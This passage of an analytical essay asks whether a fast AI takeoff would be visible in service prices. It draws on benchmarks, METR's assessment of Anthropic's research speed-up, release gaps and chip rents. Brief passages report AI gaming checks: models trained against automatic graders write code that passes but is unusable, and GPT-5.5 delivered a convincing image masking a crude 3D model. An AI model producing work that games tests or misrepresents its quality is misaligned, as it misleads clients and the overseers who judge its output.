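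The economic loop is already running within individual companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the leading AI companies' fast-growing revenue gives them more money for computing power. But their spending depends less on sales than this suggests, because their budgets still come mostly from investors. A company that convinced investors that a fast takeoff was about to begin could buy chips years before its customers paid for them.

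Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that growth could become explosive if AI did 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. That much automation would be clearly visible in hiring and pay. But automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. AI that worked mainly in research could therefore bring the economy to the threshold for explosive growth while most people who sell cognitive work had seen little change.

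The 13% is probably too low, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Their calculation assumes that tasks only people can do never slow down the rest, but they think such bottlenecks matter in practice. Automating new tasks fast enough could offset the bottlenecks.

Crossing the threshold would not by itself make the takeoff fast, because explosive growth near the threshold could take many decades to become dramatic. An illustrative calculation by Davidson and colleagues assumes fully automated software research, a little automation elsewhere and no bottlenecks. Under those assumptions, output becomes infinite within six years.

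## Which skills are automated first, and which services people buy

A fast takeoff could leave most fees unchanged if the skills that improve AI differ from the skills that clients pay for. How much they differ depends on which jobs AI developers try to automate first, and on how easily a computer can check the quality of the work.

### Why developers would start with their own job

Paleka (2025) argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that every serious AI company is trying to automate one job, AI research. Faster research improves all later models, so automating other jobs can wait unless it brings in money, investors or staff.

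Paleka expects this to make progress smooth in research and abrupt elsewhere. Companies work on research skills all the time, so they pick up easy gains as soon as these appear. Nobody has tried as hard to automate teaching or fiction writing, so easy gains there pile up until companies turn to them. Before that happens, Paleka expects a year or two in which the models on sale do much worse at such work than they could if developers tried to bring out the ability. That delay alone would hide a nine-month takeoff in those fields.

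Changes in training methods make the choice of job matter more than it used to. Early on, developers built an AI for one task at a time. From 2019 to 2023 they trained ever larger models on internet text, and the models got better at nearly everything, including tasks developers hadn't targeted. Since then, more of the gains have come from data and practice tasks that developers choose deliberately. Paleka thinks training may again start to carry over to other skills, but doubts it will improve every skill at once, because the missing skills are more specialized and less related to each other.

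In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho compares programming with writing. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs that pay around $70,000. Total pay is therefore roughly $226 billion a year for software engineers and $25 billion for writers, so a company that cared only about revenue would also start with programming.

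But the same motive leads companies toward office work. In September 2026 OpenAI said its model GPT-6 Astra could fill in online forms, update customer records and organize a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 47% less time per task. In 2025 Paleka wrote that coding agents were basically the only competent agents, a claim that was much harder to make a year later.

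### Why work that a computer can check improves first

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Every attempt needs a score. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a programming task, and a computer takes ten seconds to test each one. One machine finishes the scoring in about 28 hours, and a hundred machines finish it in about 17 minutes. If the task is a magazine article and an editor needs half an hour to judge each attempt, the scoring takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Editors also disagree with one another, so their scores would be less consistent.

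A good part of an AI researcher's day suits this method. Paleka lists tasks such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, fixing small failures, looking for bugs and raising an alarm when something goes wrong. These tasks supply many examples with clear right answers. They are also done by typing, so a company can record its own researchers and train a model to copy them. Training a model to choose which idea to pursue is much harder, because results arrive long after the choice and there are few of them to learn from.

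Automatic checks can also be wrong. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. A model trained against such a grader may learn to write code that passes but that nobody wants to use.

### What AI research consists of

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Denain, Kwon and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by task, which economists use to estimate how much of each job AI could do. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher is too vague to help, with tasks such as analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software.

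Their list is much more specific. One category, "Run", covers watching training runs and catching problems, maintaining large computer clusters, and keeping the service that customers use stable. They rate each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI can do. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of a task while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request, and at 5, it works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the three researchers' own judgments, which they describe as quite subjective.

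Several of these tasks closely resemble services that other companies buy. Keeping computers running is ordinary IT work, and writing code for an experiment is programming. Deciding which experiment to run next is more like consulting, since it means advising on how to spend a limited budget when nobody knows the answer.

But AI may not need to do research the way people do it. Denain, Kwon and Ho give the example of a memo summarizing the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they could communicate with each other in other ways. A consultant's client still wants the memo, and probably a meeting about it. AI could therefore automate research without learning some of the skills that clients pay for.

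### Six services compared

How much of a service a computer can check varies a great deal, as do the reasons why people remain necessary.

| Service | What a computer can check | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Whether the code runs, passes its tests and is fast enough | Deciding what to build, and fitting it into a company's private systems |
| Customer support | Whether the refund went through or the record changed | Calming an angry customer, and deciding when to bend a rule |
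| Translation | Missing passages, mismatched numbers, inconsistent terms | Tone and ambiguity, and liability for errors in a contract or a drug leaflet |
| Accounting | Whether the books balance and match the bank statements | Getting missing papers from the client, judging unclear cases and signing the accounts |
| Legal advice | Whether a cited case exists and a quotation is accurate | Judging risk, negotiating, and liability for bad advice |
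| Consulting | Whether the figures in a spreadsheet add up | Finding the real problem, and persuading managers to act |

Programming is the main overlap between AI research and the services people buy. It is the easiest work to check, and AI companies can train on their own engineers' work. But much paid programming depends on knowledge that only the client has. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested AI agents on ten tasks, such as getting bills right or moving customers to a new system, taken from private code licensed from real businesses. The best agent, using Anthropic's Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%.

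Many customer support requests end in a change to a database, which makes the work easier to check. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, runs an office-work test that grades agents on the final state of the databases. In another of its tests, agents search a bank's disorganized documents and then take several steps to settle a customer's problem. It is harder to check whether the customer will stay, which may not be clear for months.

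Translation is an exception to the rule that AI improves first at work that can be checked automatically. No program can fully judge a translation, yet AI was translating well in the 2010s. Developers had worked on the problem for decades and could train their systems on large numbers of texts that people had translated. Reed's explanation for coding, that language models are best at tasks in which the text itself is the work, also applies to translation. A service can therefore be exposed to AI even if its output can't be checked automatically.

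Little work in accounting, law and consulting can be checked automatically, but developers can have an expert list what a good answer must contain and a human or AI judge mark each point. This is slower than running a program but much faster than waiting to see whether a client wins a lawsuit. In a legal test with 120 tasks, Artificial Analysis also compares the work with the source documents and gives no credit to an answer that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every other criterion.

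AI does not score unusually well on programming in tests of this kind. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of tests built with the company's own experts, lists best scores in September 2026 of 75.5% for multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, 67.6% for software engineering and 61.8% for accounting. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores can't be used to rank the professions. But if AI were skilled only at code, it should score much lower in law and consulting.

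### What cheap code does to the price of a project

AI has increased the amount of code people write more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have gone into bigger or better releases. But people also have to decide what to build, review the code and get users to agree on changes, and writing code faster does little to speed up those tasks. AI companies have the same problem, since coding is only one part of research.

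The parts that AI cannot do also limit how far the price can fall. Suppose a client pays $100 for a project, and tasks that AI can do account for 30% of the cost. If those tasks become free and everything else costs the same, the price can fall to $70 at the lowest. But the remaining work may get dearer, for example because cheap code leads to more projects and there are too few people to review them. If it gets 20% dearer, the price is $84. In general,

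lowest price = original price × (1 − share automated) × (1 + change in the cost of the remaining work).

If 30% of the work is automated, a 43% rise in the cost of the rest would cancel the client's saving. But if programmers who no longer write code compete for the remaining work and its cost falls by 20%, the price drops to $56. These numbers are illustrative.

A client might also spend the saving on a bigger project. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

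The formula also shows why prices could collapse late even if AI improved at a steady pace. Suppose that each year AI takes over tasks that made up a tenth of the original cost, and pay for the remaining tasks stays the same. The price falls 10% in the first year, from $100 to $90, and 50% in the ninth, from $20 to $10. A sudden drop in price could therefore be mistaken for a sign of a takeoff. Before the collapse, the remaining human work would keep the price up, though a 30% fall in the price of programming within a year would still be easy to notice.

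### Whether AI could replace researchers and nobody else

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI won't automate research first and everything else afterward, because research takes much more than reasoning. To do a researcher's whole job, an AI would have to operate many kinds of software, work with a team and keep a complicated project on track for months. An AI that could do this, they say, could also do most other jobs. They expect AI to have displaced many ordinary workers by the time it can fully replace researchers, so the public would see the takeoff coming.

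For example, of the 14 tasks that the US job database lists for medical scientists, they counted six that need only reasoning, writing, coding or mathematics, and only one of these was among the five most important. They also see more money in ordinary work, since they estimate that the US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor for research and development.

Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, though, because they handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while an AI researcher's experiments run on computers. Mistakes also matter less in research than in most paid work. If an AI proposes 100 ideas and one is excellent, the company can test them all and keep that one, but an accountant has to get nearly every entry right. An AI that is brilliant but unreliable might therefore transform research before people trusted it to do their taxes.

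Other differences also favor automating AI research first. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so a company could afford to use an AI for some of their work even if it was still too expensive for a call center. The company also already has records of how its researchers work and needs nobody's permission to try automating their work.

AI progress could begin to speed itself up before AI can do a researcher's whole job. If AI made the remaining human researchers productive enough, the feedback loop could sustain itself while they still chose the projects. Erdil and Barnett doubt that partial automation would have such a large effect. Better programming tools have taken over a lot of research work for decades without causing an explosion in progress, which suggests to them that the tasks still left to people limit the overall pace. If so, the bottleneck that keeps the price of a software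 project from falling would also slow the takeoff.

Research could plausibly be automated first, but not necessarily long before other work. A company with millions of digital researchers might decide to automate ordinary work soon afterward, because selling that work would pay for more chips.

### Whether general ability needs practice in the economy

Reed agrees that AI companies are concentrating on coding and research, but doubts that this will quickly make AI superhuman at everything else. Most skills take practice, and companies lack the data that AI would need to practice most jobs.

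For most work, the internet offers advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing it step by step. Reed compares training on such text to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because published code is the work itself. Learning methods that need less data would not help if the relevant data do not exist.

Reed also argues that simulated practice would not be enough. An AI in a datacenter could invent customers and sell things to them, but it could not know whether real customers would behave the same way. Some of that information does not exist until someone offers a product and people decide whether to buy it. An isolated AI would therefore get better at its own tests without getting much better at the work. Reed named the essay after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

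If Reed is right, AI might become superhuman at improving code and algorithms while fees for other work hardly changed. Even then, a takeoff could not stay hidden throughout, because AI would have to learn other jobs where people could see it.

One objection is that an AI could learn on the job as people do, so its developers would only need to find a good enough learning method before releasing it. Reed answers that the developers could not tell which of the possible methods was best without trying them on a wide range of real problems.

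A second objection is that companies can build practice tasks themselves. Reed cites Mechanize, a firm that makes them, where one engineer spends about a week on one weakness in a leading model. Reed takes this slow pace as evidence that general ability will arrive piece by piece. But building practice tasks is partly programming, which automated researchers would be good at, and thousands of them could work on different weaknesses at once. They would still need to know what good work looks like in each trade. Companies could hire people from each trade to tell them or, as Reed concedes, recreate parts of the economy, though that would take time and a lot of money.

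AI companies already sell their models to businesses, and Reed notes that Anthropic can learn from its own use of AI in coding and in some marketing, communications and legal work. AI could improve at these services through internal use alone, so the work AI companies need overlaps with what clients buy in more areas than programming.

### How well AI does paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 whole projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. At the median, a project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and earned $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

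When the index came out, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8. Part of the rise comes from a better setup. The early tests allowed $30 of AI use per project, while the later ones allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had a second AI criticize the first one's drafts. Models released since July 2026 may well do better.

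A 15.8% success rate may not save a client much money. Suppose a client with a $200 project tries AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails. The AI saves $200 in 15.8% of cases, or about $32 on average, so trying it is worthwhile only if the attempt and the time spent checking the result cost less than $32 in total. This assumes that every project has the same chance of success. Clients do better if they know in advance where AI is strong. In the early results, its successes were mostly in audio work, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

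Checking also takes more work than it might seem. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and calibrated it to match human judgments of earlier models, but it overstated the success rates of two newer models by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. The judge could have caught this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model.

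AI does far better on OpenAI's GDPval test. GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, and reviewers compare the AI's work with an experienced professional's. Ho reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched the experts, although AI's economic effects were still muted. In updated results, the best model matched or beat the expert in roughly 74% of comparisons.

The gap between the two tests is probably due largely to what they leave out. OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval gives the AI only one attempt at each task, so it can't build up context or improve a draft. The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects, but it excludes work that involves dealing directly with clients, such as customer service. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks in both are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over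 a whole profession.

Recent GDPval results do not show how far AI is ahead of people now. As of October 28, 2026, OpenAI had published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, but it compares models with each other rather than with people. The top-rated model in November, Claude Opus 5.5, had a rating of 1866, against 1600 for the reference model. On the usual scale for such ratings, it would win about 82% of comparisons with that model.

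Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including these two newer ones, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. If a model meets two-thirds of the criteria on every task, a person may still have to finish every task.

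These results give some support to each side. AI is improving quickly at paid work that has little to do with AI research, as Erdil and Barnett would expect, and the sixfold rise on freelance projects does not fit Paleka's picture of neglected skills. The gap between GDPval and real work gives Reed some evidence that high test scores overstate what AI can do. But the Remote Labor Index rose without the wide deployment that Reed thinks necessary, at least in animation and architecture, where AI has had few real clients to learn from.

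Little evidence so far supports the claim that AI will take over other work abruptly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI improved steadily across many tasks at once, with few signs of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. These data cannot rule out the late surge that Paleka predicts, because Paleka expects it only after companies have finished automating research.

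Even if AI skills improve steadily, their use may spread unevenly through the economy, because better models can cost more than the work is worth. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models are worth their cost. Their test covers eleven such fields, including law, finance, software engineering and AI self-improvement. When it launched in November, the best model scored 12%. If they are right, AI developers have reason to improve their models at law and finance as well as research. The price of a contract review or a financial analysis might then change early in a takeoff, while prices stayed the same for work too cheap to justify the best models.

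## What AI developers keep for their own use and what they sell

The third premise in the argument for flat prices is that AI companies keep their best models, and much of their computing power, for themselves. Prices cannot react to an ability that nobody outside the company can buy. In 2026 Anthropic let METR's researchers study how fast its models were improving, including models it had not released. Comparing their findings with the progress seen in released models is the best available test of whether outsiders can see an acceleration.

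### METR's estimate

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

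The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. METR tried other reasonable methods and got figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

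METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80% of the total increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. People still do much of the work. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told it there were signs this could come soon.

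Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up were also removed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the full report. METR writes that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

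### The picture without unreleased models

Leaving out the unreleased models changes the shape of the trend more than its speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate only from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

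A one-time jump in AI capability and a lasting increase in the pace of progress can look the same for months. Suppose a company's models gain 14 points a year on a capability index. If a new model scores 7 points above the trend and the old pace continues from there, the models will have gained 14 points after six months and 21 after a year. If there is no jump but the pace doubles to 28 points a year, they will have gained 14 points after six months and 28 after a year. Telling the two cases apart requires results from the newest models, which a company is least likely to have released.

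Scores from unreleased models still leave the pace of progress uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph, found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. He suspects the true figure was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently.

In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, arguing that Anthropic's speed-up is visible in the ordinary public index without any internal models. OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason through problems step by step. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI coding agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year or so later.

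The public data fit this explanation fairly well. Epoch AI finds that the best scores across the industry began improving 90% faster in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period. If the whole industry had already sped up by then, including the other developers should shrink the later speed-up, and it does, from 1.9 to 1.4. But METR saw evidence about the causes that nostalgebraist did not see and the public cannot check. Outsiders could see that Anthropic's models were improving faster, but not whether AI was the reason, which they would need to know to recognize a takeoff.

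Some people who follow AI for a living did not expect the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Before METR's report, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace all human researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterwards they all expected it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. These people already had access to the released models and to every published price and wage figure, yet they changed their minds after reading a redacted report. Mowshowitz himself changed his view only slightly, and says that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier.

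AI companies' public statements about themselves can be incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the speedup had plausibly already passed 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

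The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI was contributing much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

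Before METR's assessment, outsiders had only fragmentary evidence. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this meant coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. In April 2026, Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold gain without making clear what it meant or how it had surveyed its staff. In May, METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought provided little evidence about the level of risk.

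### What a release gap hides

The release gap is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its sale to outsiders. The progress that outsiders can't yet buy equals the gap multiplied by the pace of progress. A three-month gap holds back three months of progress at the old pace, but the equivalent of six months if the pace doubles and thirty months if it rises tenfold.

A steady gap would not hide a takeoff for long, however. If a company always released its models three months after it began using them, outsiders would see the same acceleration as insiders, three months later. In a nine-month takeoff, that would leave six months for prices to react. To hide the takeoff until the end, the company would have to keep lengthening the gap or stop releasing new models. Outsiders would notice an abrupt stop, though a company could have other reasons for one, such as a safety problem.

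The known gaps between what developers have and what they sell vary. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on GPT-4 before it released the model in 2023. Two of the unreleased models in METR's graph have the same dates as models that Anthropic released. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same model, and the scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year. This comparison does not cover other models that Anthropic had in October 2026 and had not released in any version.

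A company can also keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker version. One researcher expects developers to train a large model, keep it private, and use it to teach smaller models that cost less to serve to customers. Outsiders would then never get the best model. Even when customers have the same model as the company, the company can use far more computing power to run it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users do.

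### Computing power for research or for customers

An AI company cannot use the same chip to run experiments and serve customers at once. A company that wants the most from its chips will move them from sales to research as long as another hour of research is worth more to it than another hour of sales. The value of research is hard to observe because it comes later, as better models, while sales bring in money immediately.

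Some estimates of the value of research are very high. Cotra starts from METR's finding that the pace of overall progress has about doubled. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, and AI is helping mainly with the algorithms, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. That improvement depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must have multiplied researchers' work by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, the present figure may be nearer 10.

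Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Such reports are unreliable, and Cotra's calculation depends on the disputed assumption that more work can partly make up for fewer experiments. But if either figure is roughly right, these models are very valuable to Anthropic's own researchers.

The share of OpenAI's research computing power that goes to AI for internal coding reportedly rose 100-fold in six months. It must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but the reported rise doesn't show how large it has become. dprkay says that an OpenAI researcher who used more AI than 90% of colleagues was using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. If that is the price customers pay and the true cost is a tenth of it, as dprkay supposes, the researcher's use costs $750 a day, or about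 $190,000 over 250 working days. A few more doublings would make this hard to afford.

By one estimate, AI developers have been shifting computing power from research to serving customers. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel cites a figure that running models took about a quarter of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024, and guesses that the share is now half or more. He thinks the companies would prefer to use it for training, since they expect today's models to look very poor within a year. Outsiders have no good way of checking the split. METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project before METR reached a conclusion.

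### How research could keep AI labor expensive

Heavy research use could keep prices up even for work that AI can already do and that the companies are willing to sell. Suppose a chip does two hours of human work in one hour. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, AI labor costs $1.50 per hour of human work. If AI companies want chips for research so badly that the rent rises to $60, the same labor costs $30. A support agent who earns $20 an hour would be too expensive to keep in the first case and cheaper than AI in the second. A programmer on $64 an hour, roughly the US median, would lose out in both. (All the rents and the chip's output here are illustrative.)

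The economist Pascual Restrepo derives a similar rule for an economy in which AI can do all work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, finds that wages end up at the value of the computing power needed to replicate what a person does:

wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to do the same work.

In the example, replicating an hour of work takes half a chip-hour, so the hourly wage is $1.50 at a chip rent of $3 an hour and $30 at a rent of $60. People who can do several kinds of work earn most by doing whichever would take AI the most computing power, because that frees more chips for other uses. If they could also do a job that takes AI four chip-hours per hour of work, they would earn $12 an hour at a rent of $3. One service could become very cheap while the people who used to provide it earned much more doing something else.

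Restrepo uses the term "accessory work" for work the economy can keep growing without, which may include crafts, hospitality and some customer support. Companies might leave this work to people because it isn't worth using scarce chips on. These workers earn less than it would cost to replace them, because there are already plenty of people to do the work.

Restrepo's result describes where wages settle in the long run, with competitive markets and ever more computing power. It does not describe a takeoff, because growth never becomes explosive in his model. When AI does science, the pace of progress is tied to the growth of computing power. The wage rule is still useful for thinking about a takeoff because it separates the price of a chip from the amount of work the chip can do.

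In a software-only takeoff, better algorithms would let the same chip do more work, say 20 hours of human work per hour instead of two. At a chip rent of $60 an hour, the price of AI labor would then fall from $30 to $3 per hour of human work. It would stay at $30 only if the rent rose as fast as the work each chip can do, to $600 an hour. That could happen if better models made research that much more valuable. But this would be a very large increase in rents, and outsiders can observe at least some rents.

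Patel calculates that if one of Nvidia's H100 chips could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at engineers' current pay. That is about 15 times the price on the spot market, where buyers rent chips at short notice. He doubts that ten million extra engineers would make each one much less valuable, because economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, though he allows that AI might arrive too suddenly for that comparison to hold. A commenter on his essay expects the rent to fall back to perhaps $50,000 once coding agents have taken over the work.

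So far rents have risen much less than that. Spot prices are more than 40% above their low point in February 2026. AI companies pay more than the spot price because they need security and large numbers of chips in one place. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the spot price. We can't conclude from these increases that research is driving up prices, because demand from customers would have the same effect.

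The supply of chips also limits how quickly rents could come down. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the leading companies' computing power triples each year, through better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and a shift of production away from other devices (1.8 times). That shift will start to run out by the end of 2027. Patel also estimates that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is going to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies used much more of it for research, other buyers would be affected.

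Scarce chips would protect some kinds of human work more than others. Dwarkesh Patel expects low-value uses of AI, such as generating short videos, to become too expensive. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage the price of the best models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. But it also expects those smaller models to match today's best quickly, because the AI performance available from each chip keeps improving. Buyers who can wait would get better AI for their money later, which would also delay the pressure on human fees for simpler work.

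### Why a company might sell its best models anyway

AI researchers disagree about what the companies will do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models for themselves, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend on things such as company culture and government.

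The interviewees are a small and possibly unusual group. The interviewers invited 182 people, some of them recommended by other interviewees, and used AI to sort the answers to the narrower question. The interviews also came before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so the interviewees were guessing about a choice the companies had barely faced.

Twelve of the interviewees raised the risk of helping competitors, since a company that sold an AI able to do research would be adding to its rivals' research capacity. Ten mentioned limited computing power, and one suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of AI researchers' salaries. Six mentioned security, including the risk that outsiders would copy the model's capabilities.

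Ten of the interviewees thought that financial pressure would push the companies to sell. One of them, a startup founder, said the companies have to keep raising money and investors want to see revenue grow. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached an annual rate of about $105 billion by August 2026. Todd estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 8 times on an annualized basis in the part of 2026 he covers, faster than in either of the previous two years. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, has come to make up a larger share of the total. Patel expects Anthropic alone to end the year with $100–150 billion of revenue.

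Holding back a model can be expensive. If a new model would bring in, for illustration, an extra $2 billion a month, a three-month delay would cost $6 billion, enough to cover Google's rental of 110,000 chips from SpaceX for more than six months. A company that thought computing power was the key to winning would have to weigh those chips against whatever it gained from three months of exclusive use of the model.

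A company that kept its newest model for its own use could still sell the previous one. If that model was still the best on the market, the company could keep charging high prices for it. Patel estimates that Anthropic's margin, the share of the price left after the cost of running the model, rose from 40% in 2025 to probably over 80% for its Fable models in 2026. At 80%, a customer pays $5 for something that costs $1 to run. The main pressure to release the new model is the risk that a rival will release something better.

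Rivals have so far been close enough to threaten a company that withholds its best model, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have followed the best ones within months. Todd expects this competition to keep the price of AI below the value of the work it does. If the pattern continued, a company that kept a model private would delay its effect on the market by only some months, until someone else offered one as good.

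The limit might not hold in a takeoff. Followers can keep up when everyone is improving at a similar pace, but if only the leader's progress sped up tenfold, work that took the leader three months would take them thirty months. Keeping the best model private would also slow followers, because they could not train their own models on its answers.

Competition can eliminate a developer's profit margin but not the cost of chips, which even open-weight models need to run. If a chip costs $60 an hour, nobody could sell the AI labor in the earlier example for much less than $30.

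## Contracts, wages and fees that change slowly

Even if an AI company sells a model that can do a job for much less than people charge, the price of the human work could stay the same for months. This is the fifth premise in the argument for flat prices. Economists have measured how slowly prices and pay change in ordinary times, but they have much less evidence about a sudden, very cheap substitute for office work, so those measurements are only a starting point.

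### Why a price stays put

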